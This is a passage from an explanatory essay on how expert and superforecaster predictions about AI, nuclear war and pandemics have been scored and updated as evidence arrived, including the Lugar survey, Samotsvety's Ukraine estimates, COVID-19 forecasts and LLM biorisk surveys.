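The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and some should provide stronger evidence about which group to trust. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts thus considered a yes nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the superforecasters considered a no only 1.09 times as likely as the experts did. Other questions will provide almost no evidence. For example, both groups expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

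### Forecasts scored after 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts over longer periods. In 1988, 13 people predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997, 34 people did the same. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. The study compared specialists in each subject with other highly educated forecasters and with the rule of always predicting no change. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

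| Forecast | Specialists | Generalists | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In forecasts about which countries would become nuclear powers, nobody beat a prediction of "no change" over five years, but specialists did much better than it over longer periods. They had given an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, and 9% to the cases in which none did. The XPT participants' failure to beat simple rules after less than three years is therefore only weak evidence against their forecasting ability. They may compare better in 2030 or 2050, once more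 has changed. Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, however, so after 25 years of results an outsider would have had good reason to trust specialists on nuclear powers but no reason to prefer them on borders.

The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which people had a fair chance of doing well, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, attributes the high accuracy to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The answer scale went up in steps of 10%, so people had to round small risks to 10% or zero. About 65% of all answers were zero.

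In 1997 the participants also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists, who had the better record on which countries would build bombs, gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years, while the others gave 13%. For the next 100 years, the averages were 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled does not help estimate the risk of nuclear war by 2097. The XPT had much the same problem with different people and risks.

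The agreement about 100 years may be partly an arithmetical accident. If a risk stays at *f* per period and the periods are independent, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A risk of 5% per decade adds up to about 40% over a century, which is what the specialists forecast. A risk of 13% per decade adds up to about 75%, but the others forecast 42%. The comparison is rough because averages hide a lot of variation between people and the risk could change over time, but the study found that people generally raised their forecasts too little as the period grew longer, and that the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. The two groups may have agreed about 2097 only because the others' long-term forecast was lower than their forecast for the next decade implied.

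Scores on the nuclear war question itself are a poor guide to skill, because no war happened. When an event doesn't occur, the Brier score is the forecast probability squared, so whoever gave the lowest probability scores best. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average score over the two periods would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the specialists would have looked like the worse forecasters. An outsider who rewards low forecasts of disaster whenever a year passes without one is partly rewarding luck, and can't tell how much.

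### Asking the forecasters again

These scores compare forecasts from 2022, or from 1988 and 1997, with what happened later, so they don't measure convergence. Measuring it would require asking the same people for their long-run forecasts again. A superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2% chance may now put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, or may still put it at 0.38% because they think solving mathematics problems has little to do with causing extinction, and their accuracy score would be the same either way.

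The institute had an early opportunity to see whether new evidence would change the forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 had already proved wrong, and that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was outside the forecasters' 90% range. But the forecasts had closed on October 31, 2022, and the participants were not updating them. The institute planned to run further tournaments, but its account of the 2025 scoring contains no new long-run forecasts from the 169 participants and doesn't indicate that anyone has asked for them since the first questions resolved.

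The 2023 study came closest to a second round. It questioned some of the XPT's skeptics again within a year, but it ended more than two years before the Olympiad result.

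## Nuclear risk: learning from events that do not happen

AI benchmarks produce new results every few months, but the main result available to forecasters of nuclear war since 1945 has been another year without a nuclear attack. Each such year is very weak evidence for whoever gave the lower probability.

### The arithmetic of quiet years

Suppose one expert puts the risk of a nuclear attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first gives a quiet year a 99% chance and the second gives it 99.9%. After one such year, an onlooker should multiply the odds that the second expert is right by

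0.999 / 0.99 = 1.009

Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same amount, so the number of years needed for a tenfold shift is

ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 2.303 / 0.00905 ≈ 254

The eight decades since Nagasaki have only about doubled the odds in favor of the lower figure. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would have lowered their estimate of the annual risk from 0.55% to 0.39%. Even this small update assumes that the risk has stayed constant, so that what happened in 1975 is evidence about the risk in 2026.

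Quiet years test high estimates much better than low ones. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he allowed that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over a decade, and suggested a figure ten times lower. If these were fixed annual risks of 20% and 2%, about eleven quiet years would shift the odds tenfold toward the lower estimate, and the nineteen years since 2007 would have shifted them by a factor of 47. But most disagreements among today's forecasters are about much lower risks.

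### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. The 85 who replied included former defense secretaries and a former head of the CIA. Lugar (2005) warned in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that the survey was not a scientific poll.

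The median respondent put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 10% within five years and 20% within ten. Individual answers varied widely. For the five-year question, six people answered zero or close to it, and nine answered 50% or more. For the ten-year question, four people were certain that an attack would happen.

No attack happened, which proved those four wrong but was only weak evidence against the others' forecasts. The median respondent had given a decade without an attack an 80% chance. Someone who put the risk at 2% had given it 98%, so the outcome favored the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.2. Even at the median's implied rate of 2.2% a year, 21 years without an attack would be more likely than not.

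It is easy to read too much into such a record. The survey's median forecast for a "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city was 25% over five years, which implies a 75% chance of no such attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless remarked, with a year of the forecast period left, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

The survey's questions about new nuclear states were more revealing, because a forecast could miss by several countries. The median respondent expected four new nuclear powers within ten years and six within twenty. North Korea, which held its first test in 2006, is the only country that might count. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three predicted fewer than two. The others had reason to lower their forecasts of an attack too, at least if they had expected the danger to come from new nuclear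 states.

Specialists may still be good at judging *which* countries will build a bomb. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports a score of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on the 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997. This score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where a country went nuclear than to one where it did not. It measures only ranking, so a forecaster can score almost perfectly and still expect far too many countries to go nuclear.

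### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the chance that 110 experts and 41 superforecasters gave to nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the US public said 10%.

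The experts disagreed with each other more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. A quarter of them gave forecasts of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Years of experience in the field made no significant difference to their forecasts, so experts who had seen more years pass without a nuclear catastrophe did not give noticeably lower ones.

The median expert forecast was equivalent to 2.2% a year in the earlier Lugar survey and about 0.1% a year in the XPT. This difference does not show that experts became less worried, because the Lugar survey asked about any nuclear attack, while the XPT asked about the death of a tenth of humanity.

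If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, the odds that the median superforecaster was right rather than the median expert would rise by only 4% (0.99/0.95). Williams and colleagues therefore also asked forecasters about events that might happen by 2030, and how each would change their long-run forecast. The table applies each group's median multiplier to its median forecast. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a year.

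| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: new forecast | Super-forecasters: chance | Super-forecasters: new forecast | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Forecasts today) | | 5% | | 1% | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 15.5% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 12.7 | 1.85 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 11.5% | 19% | 1.9% | 9.6 | 1.90 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 7.5% | 30% | 1.2% | 6.3 | 1.90 |
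| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 7% | 6.5% | 1% | 6.0 | 2.01 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 13.3 | 1.25 |

All five events would widen the gap in percentage points, and only the deliberate use of a nuclear weapon would narrow it in log odds. If the events do not happen, the effect should be the opposite, because expected updates must balance. Five years without an invasion of Taiwan, for example, should lower the experts' forecast to about 2.8% and the superforecasters' to 0.8%, which would halve the gap in percentage points and cut it by a fifth in log odds. Forecasters can therefore learn from an event not happening, provided they had thought it fairly likely and closely tied to nuclear war.

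These figures are rough, because medians from different questions need not be consistent, and only 36 experts answered the question about the effect of an invasion. The implied effect may also be too large. If avoiding an invasion would cut the experts' forecast from 5% to 2.8%, the possibility of one accounts for over 40% of the risk they see. Yet when Williams and colleagues asked which rivalry would be the main cause of a catastrophe, the typical expert gave China and the United States only 10–15%. An invasion might signal a wider breakdown, which would explain part of the difference. Or the experts, like Tetlock's, may have overstated how much the event would change their forecasts.

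Many other events would leave the median participant's forecast unchanged, including a North Korean nuclear test, summits between rivals and an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

The two groups agreed more closely about what would lower the risk. Their favorite policy was a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. Their second choice was "failsafe reviews," in which each government looks for ways its own weapons could go off by accident or in response to a false alarm. Experts thought these would cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%. The other four policies were a test ban, a ban on producing material for bombs, limits on AI in nuclear command systems, and an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch. Experts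 thought all six together would cut the risk by 50%, and superforecasters by 42%.

For these questions, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only a policy's effects, not what its adoption would reveal about the world. This removed an ambiguity in the 2023 study of AI risk. Neither group expected much action, and the median expert gave each of the two favorite policies a 15% chance of adoption.

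### Ukraine as a test of fast evidence

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In early March, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong competition record, pooled eight people's estimates of the chance of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, then published his own estimates for the same steps in the calculation and reached a final figure 15 times higher.

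| Step | Forecasting group | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, well-informed residents fail to escape first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of those present who die | 78% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Chance of dying within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

They almost agreed about how likely a nuclear war was. On a log scale, nearly half of their disagreement came from the second step, which depends on whether anyone can contain a nuclear war once it starts, and over a third came from the chance of escape.

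The disagreement about escape was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after the first nuclear strikes in Europe, while Samotsvety meant readers who would leave at earlier warning signs. The forecasters' explanation was enough, without any new event, for him to agree that such readers would have a better chance.

Scoblic and the forecasters discussed the question about escalation without settling it. Scoblic objected that 18% was a confident answer to a question that strategists had debated since the start of the Cold War. He cited John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, who said that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The forecasters replied that uncertainty does not have to mean 50%. If a war could end in four ways, they argued, a person who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the result depends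 on how one divides the possibilities. Splitting "containment" into containment on one battlefield, in one region and in one country would make a wider war look unlikely before anyone considered any evidence.

Only a nuclear war would test this step directly, and specialists disagree about it. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops in which 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters estimated how invented crises might escalate. In about two-thirds of cases, the estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop at each stage than to go on to the next. In one crisis involving China, however, estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimates implied an all-out war after about eleven seconds, while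 another's implied a wait of over 2,000 times the age of the universe. The estimates were unrelated to participants' areas of expertise.

The workshops also suggest why early warnings might not make forecasts converge. The average participant was 70–75% sure of the route by which a crisis would reach all-out war, but for each crisis the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. An adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert would alarm a participant who expected an alert on the way to war, but might mean little to one who expected a sudden strike.

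By October 2022, Russia was losing ground and had announced a partial mobilization. Samotsvety (2022) gathered seven forecasters, who put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Individual answers ranged from 0.5% to 42%. The chance of a strike on London, calculated step by step, rose from 0.012% a month in March to about 0.02%. But when the group asked its members for that chance directly, their answers averaged 0.066%. The direct question covered some ways a strike on London could happen that the steps left out, but it also covered a shorter period. The estimate thus changed more with the form of the question than it had over seven months of war.

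The year passed without nuclear use, which shifts the odds between the two extreme forecasters toward the less worried one by a factor of 0.995/0.58, or 1.7. It would take sixty quiet years to shift the odds between the two experts at the start of this section by as much. A crisis can therefore greatly speed up learning, though even the forecaster who said 42% had thought nuclear use less likely than not. In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi called scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless" for judging forecasts of nuclear war. This seems right for London, where every plausible forecast was a small fraction of a percent, but too pessimistic for Ukraine.

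Alarm brought some people's forecasts closer together for a while. A former senior US official had told a Samotsvety member that there was a 20% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons by the end of 2022. The member first thought this was too high, but by October found it reasonable and regretted not having deferred to the official more. The following months without nuclear use were a reason to move partway back toward the lower estimate.

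High forecasts can also help to prevent what they predict. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a US intelligence assessment from that autumn, which gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Fear of nuclear war apparently led American diplomats to warn Moscow of the consequences. Russia withdrew from the city in November, before any encirclement, so nobody can score the forecast. It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed to preventing a nuclear strike.

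### Two ways to read a near miss

Samotsvety's March estimate was low partly because its forecasters thought that governments had found new ways to calm a crisis and had learned from close calls. They therefore considered existing estimates of nuclear war too high. Scoblic drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the forecasters cited, dates from 1963, and that several arms control treaties had since collapsed. Important documents about the 1983 war scare over Able Archer, a NATO exercise, had become public only in 2021. Even if historians had learned the right lessons, those lessons would reduce the risk only if Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had learned them too.

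Both readings of a near miss can be rational. Suppose one expert believes that the only difference between a dangerous world and a safe one is that the dangerous world has three near misses a decade instead of one. For her, a near miss triples the odds that the world is dangerous. Another expert believes that near misses are equally common in both worlds, but 30% of them lead to war in the dangerous world and only 3% in the safe one. For him, a near miss that ends peacefully has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.97 ≈ 0.72, so the odds that the world is dangerous fall by about 28%.

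Someone with no opinion about how often close calls occur, or how often they end in a nuclear detonation, can estimate both rates with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule estimates the chance of an event that has happened *k* times in *n* opportunities as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A commenter on Scoblic's critique applied it after counting 16 close calls in 69 years, none of which led to a detonation. The chance of a close call next year is then 17/71, or 24%, and the chance that it ends in a detonation is 1/18, or about 6%. Multiplying them gives a risk of about 1.3% a year.

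With one more year of data, the estimate becomes 18/72 × 1/19 = 1.316% if that year contains a close call that ends safely, and 17/72 × 1/18 = 1.312% if it contains none. A safe close call raises the estimated rate of close calls but lowers the estimated rate at which they end in disaster, and the two effects almost exactly cancel out. How a close call changes a forecast therefore depends mainly on what the forecaster already believed about these two rates.

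Commenters also disagreed about how representative each case is. One recalled that Boris Yeltsin once had his nuclear briefcase open while a scientific rocket that resembled an American missile was in the air. Yeltsin waited, and the rocket turned away from Russia. The commenter doubted that Putin would be as patient after months of hostility with the West. The commenter who had counted the close calls replied that warning systems have improved and that their operators now know from experience what false alarms look like. This dispute matters because forecasters recruited by the prediction platform Metaculus considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation in 2022, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*.

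The experts in the 2024 survey were similarly divided. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030, 49% of them would raise their forecast of a catastrophe. But about 15% of all participants would lower theirs, and some said this was because the shock might push governments to act.

### Asking again after a crisis

Williams and colleagues report that in February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely. When pollsters asked the same question in February 2024, 67% did. The share had nearly doubled over two years in which no nuclear weapons were used. Different companies ran the two surveys with different respondents, and fewer people answered "don't know" the second time, so we can't tell from the figures how many individuals changed their minds.

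The 2024 expert survey could support a better comparison, because its forecasts predate several nuclear-related crises. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and in May the two countries fought for four days. One survey question was about a terrorist attack in India that killed at least 30 people and that India blamed on terrorists based in Pakistan. Another was about fighting with more than 500 deaths in a year. The events fell short of both thresholds, even though two nuclear-armed states had attacked each other's territory. The experts had not said how a smaller clash would affect their view of nuclear risk. Some may now worry more because the fighting began so easily, while others may worry less because it ended so quickly.

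Israel and the United States have also attacked Iran since the survey. The attacks could lower the chance that Iran builds a bomb by 2030, which the median expert put at 25%, or strengthen Iran's reasons for wanting one. A second round with the same 151 people could show which interpretation they chose, and whether the two groups moved in the same direction. It would be most useful with separate questions about how often they now expect such crises and how likely each one is to end in nuclear war.

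## Pandemics: fast feedback on cases, slow feedback on causes

Unlike nuclear war, COVID-19 gave forecasters a large disaster with a new official case count every day. Specialists' forecasts of the next week's cases improved within about a month, but after almost seven years they still disagree about where the virus came from.

### Thirteen weekly surveys

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports weekly surveys about the US outbreak, conducted between mid-February and mid-May 2020. The 41 participants, about 19 of whom took part in a typical week, were specialists in modeling infectious disease. Each survey opened on a Monday and asked how many confirmed cases the country would have by Sunday, so the experts could see the answer before the next survey began. From March 9, the researchers also gave them feedback on their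 earlier predictions.

The researchers combined the answers with a linear pool, which averages the probabilities the experts gave to each possible outcome. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% below the true count. In the next nine, its average error was 2.5%, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. The researchers compared the experts with an imaginary unskilled forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the answers the experts considered possible. The typical expert did worse than this forecaster in the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight.

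Some of the improvement probably came from learning, but the question also became easier. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) quotes US totals from the surveys' records of 33,404 cases on March 22 and 139,061 a week later. An expert who predicted only half of that week's growth would have forecast a total 38% too low. In a week when the total grows by 15%, the same mistake makes the forecast only 6.5% too low. By May the total was growing far more slowly than in March.

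Did the experts also move closer to each other? The published results mostly describe the spread of the pool, which mixes two things:

variance of the pool = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual means

A narrowing pool is only indirect evidence of convergence, because the pool would be wide even if all 19 experts gave the same very wide range. For more distant dates, the pool did not narrow steadily anyway. Five of the surveys asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The lower end of the pool's range rose from 6,000 on March 16 to 118,000 on May 4, partly because deaths already counted set a floor. The upper end fell from 1.7 million on March 30 to 517,000 on April 20, then rose again to 1.2 million on May 4. These figures understate the rebound, because the May 4 figure comes from an 80% interval and the earlier ones come from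 90% intervals.

The forecasts were still useful. The actual death toll, 336,802, fell inside all five ranges, although the pool's medians were too low, at about 150,000 to just over 250,000. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

All thirteen of the pool's 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the actual count. McAndrew and Reich wonder whether the intervals were too wide, but thirteen perfectly calibrated intervals would all contain the count about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 25%). In the survey of March 16–17, though, 15 of the 18 individual experts gave a highest possible figure for March 29 that turned out to be too low, according to Recchia and colleagues. The pool did better than its members because averaging differing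 forecasts produces a wide range. If the experts had converged in early March, they would probably have settled on a number that was much too small.

The experts also estimated that testing had detected between 6% and 16% of infections, depending on the week, although nobody could count the total. Computer models at the time produced similar estimates, and McAndrew and Reich suspect that the experts relied on them. Models fitted a year later put the number of infections in early March 2020 a hundred to a thousand times higher. The experts and the earlier models had agreed with each other, but there was no Sunday total of infections to correct them.

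The surveys also collected conditional forecasts, which were hard to score even when the outcome was clear. On April 27 the pool predicted that Georgia would have 1,044 new cases a day in mid-May if it kept loosening its restrictions, and 487 if it did not. Three days later the state extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich treat this as closer to not loosening, which makes the pool's error 18%. But Georgia had already begun to reopen, and someone who gave that more weight would score the other forecast instead and find an error of 75%.

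### British experts and the British public

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 UK experts, mostly statisticians, modelers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the end of the year. For each, they also gave a range they were 75% sure would contain the answer. The last two columns show how often the ranges contained the answer.

| Forecast | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges | Public's ranges |
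|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. The most numerate quarter of the public did only slightly better, at 0.7. The experts may have done better simply because they knew the early published estimates of the fatality rate. Only the first outcome in the table is an official count, and the others depend on one research team's later estimate of that rate.

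The experts' and the public's median forecasts of deaths differed by a factor of 1.5, but the true figure was 2.5 times the experts' median. An observer in April who took the rough agreement between the groups as a sign of reliability would have been badly misled, though the error soon became clear as new counts arrived. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March 2020 in which the median forecast of deaths by the end of the year proved too low within 16 days, so a forecaster who gave that figure could no longer claim that later events would prove her right.

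### Where the virus came from

The two main explanations are that the virus passed naturally to people from an infected animal and that it escaped in a research-related accident. Because the question is about the past, a single discovery could in principle settle it.

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries, conducted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The median respondent gave a natural origin a 90% chance, and the mean was 77%. Answers covered almost the whole scale, with 42 people more than 95% sure of a natural origin and five giving it 10% or less. Answers did not differ significantly between epidemiologists and virologists, or between people who knew many of the main studies and people who knew few. Only 15% of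 the specialists invited took part. The organizers excluded countries without political freedom, such as China and Russia, because experts there might have come under pressure.

US intelligence agencies have reported their positions on COVID-19's origins several times, a rare case of the same bodies answering the same question repeatedly. The first row of the table comes from the *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, and the second from a report by ODNI (2023). The third comes from a memo that the advocacy group U.S. Right To Know obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. That row rests on the assumption that the last undecided agency stayed undecided.

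| | Natural origin | Laboratory | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The number of agencies favoring a natural origin has not changed, while some undecided agencies have come to favor a laboratory origin. The agencies have therefore become more evenly split.

Publicly known new evidence explains little of this movement. The CIA, the agency that moved in January 2025, did so after reanalyzing the same data, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. It had "low confidence" in the result, a label agencies use when evidence is thin or contradictory. According to the memo, two agencies changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the released version hides which agencies they were and what they had learned. The FBI and the Department of Energy both favored a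 laboratory accident in 2023, but "for different reasons," so a discovery that changed one agency's mind might not change the other's.

In June 2025, an advisory group of 27 scientists appointed by the World Health Organization (WHO) instead concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested natural spillover, although it could not rule out a laboratory accident (WHO, 2025). China had not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories.

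The argument has continued through 2026. In June Tulsi Gabbard, then the departing director of national intelligence, released files that she said showed that Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official during the pandemic, had funded the research that caused it. DiResta (2026) disputes that reading in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Fauci's diaries a month later revived the debate.

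### The same market, opposite conclusions

Some people have tried to settle the question with explicit Bayesian calculations, which at least make the disagreement visible because the analyst has to write down a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a calculation with four likelihood ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12), all in favor of a laboratory, which multiply to odds of about 14,900 to 1. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman writes that the blogger arrived at odds of 17 to 1 for an origin at a Wuhan market, and criticizes that result. The two calculations are 12.4 apart in log odds, more than twice the distance between the two camps in the 2023 study of AI risk.

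Much of that gap concerns the early cases at the market. Weissman traces Alexander's result to a single factor of 5,000, applied because the first known cases appeared there. Without that factor, Alexander's evidence would favor a laboratory by about 300 to 1. In the other calculation, which also uses market cases, the pattern of when and where vendors fell ill favors a laboratory by 12 to 1.

A factor of 5,000 is less strange than it sounds. Suppose that an outbreak that began at the market would have a 50% chance of first coming to light there. It is harder to estimate the chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first come to light there. Someone who thinks of the market as one of thousands of places in a large city might say 0.01%, which gives a ratio of 5,000. Someone else might say 10%, which gives a ratio of 5, reasoning that a virus spreads easily in a crowded market and that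 doctors who already suspected the market would find more cases there. (These percentages are illustrative.) Nobody can rerun the outbreak to see who is right. According to the statistics blog, too, the main difficulty lies in the likelihoods, much more than in the priors.

Extreme ratios also cause trouble for anyone who averages opposing estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a $100,000 debate in which the entrepreneur Saar Wilf argued for a laboratory leak and lost to Peter Miller. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that when the judges could not choose between the two sides' numbers, they used something like an average. If one side gives odds of 10 to 1 for a laboratory and the other gives 5,000 to 1 for the market, the midpoint in log odds is 22 to 1 for the market. Wilf has an interest in this explanation, but the arithmetic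 is right and applies to any panel that averages log odds.

ODNI attributes the intelligence agencies' disagreement about the origin of COVID-19 mainly to how they weigh intelligence reports and scientific papers, and how they treat the gaps in both. Some of those gaps come from China's secrecy, which a person who already suspects a leak may read as a cover-up. The 2021 summary attributed the secrecy partly to the Chinese government's own uncertainty about what an investigation would find and partly to frustration at political pressure, either of which could be present with or without a leak. Several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology also fell ill in the fall of 2019, but ODNI judged that this "neither supports nor refutes" either explanation, which in Bayesian terms is a likelihood ratio of 1.

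Still, some evidence could persuade both sides. The agencies named two findings that would allow a firmer answer: the route by which the virus passed from an animal to a person, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Almost anyone would give either finding a very large likelihood ratio. The disagreement lasts because neither has been found, so the two sides are left arguing over evidence that they interpret differently.

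Settling the origin of COVID-19 might not make forecasts of the next pandemic converge. Ackerman and colleagues asked people what they would think if COVID-19 turned out to be a research accident. 42% would consider an accident more likely next time, 47% would not change their estimate, and 11% would consider it less likely. Perhaps this last group expected governments to respond by making laboratories safer.

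### AI and human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines a slow question with a fast one. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.

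Respondents had thought this result was still years away, but a model had already achieved it by the time the study came out. The experts had said what they would believe if this happened, so if they meant it, the median should have moved to near 1.5% once they learned that it had happened.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists that the institute recruited after August 2025. The panel forecast almost the same event, under a slightly broader definition that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, and three-quarters of the panelists gave 1% or less.

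This test is imperfect because the panel was different and included a larger share of superforecasters, and some members may not have known about the virology result. The condition also probably meant less once it came true. Respondents who imagined a model matching virologists several years in the future probably imagined that it would be very capable in other ways too. When a model passed the test so early, forecasters could reasonably conclude that the test was easier, or less relevant to real laboratory work, than it had seemed. Forecasters who reason this way will often update less than their conditional forecasts implied, so an observer could not distinguish them from Tetlock's hedgehogs.

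### A trial and a second survey

The later survey was mainly meant to find out how people would respond to an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, had given 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. A randomly chosen half could use LLMs as well as the internet. The forecasters predicted how many would complete all three of the most important tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
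|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, though their exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. In the XPT, however, the specialists had better anticipated AI's progress, so neither kind of forecaster has a general advantage on questions about AI.

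Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and forecast the risk of an epidemic again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues compared the same 65 people at both times, so dropout can't explain the change.

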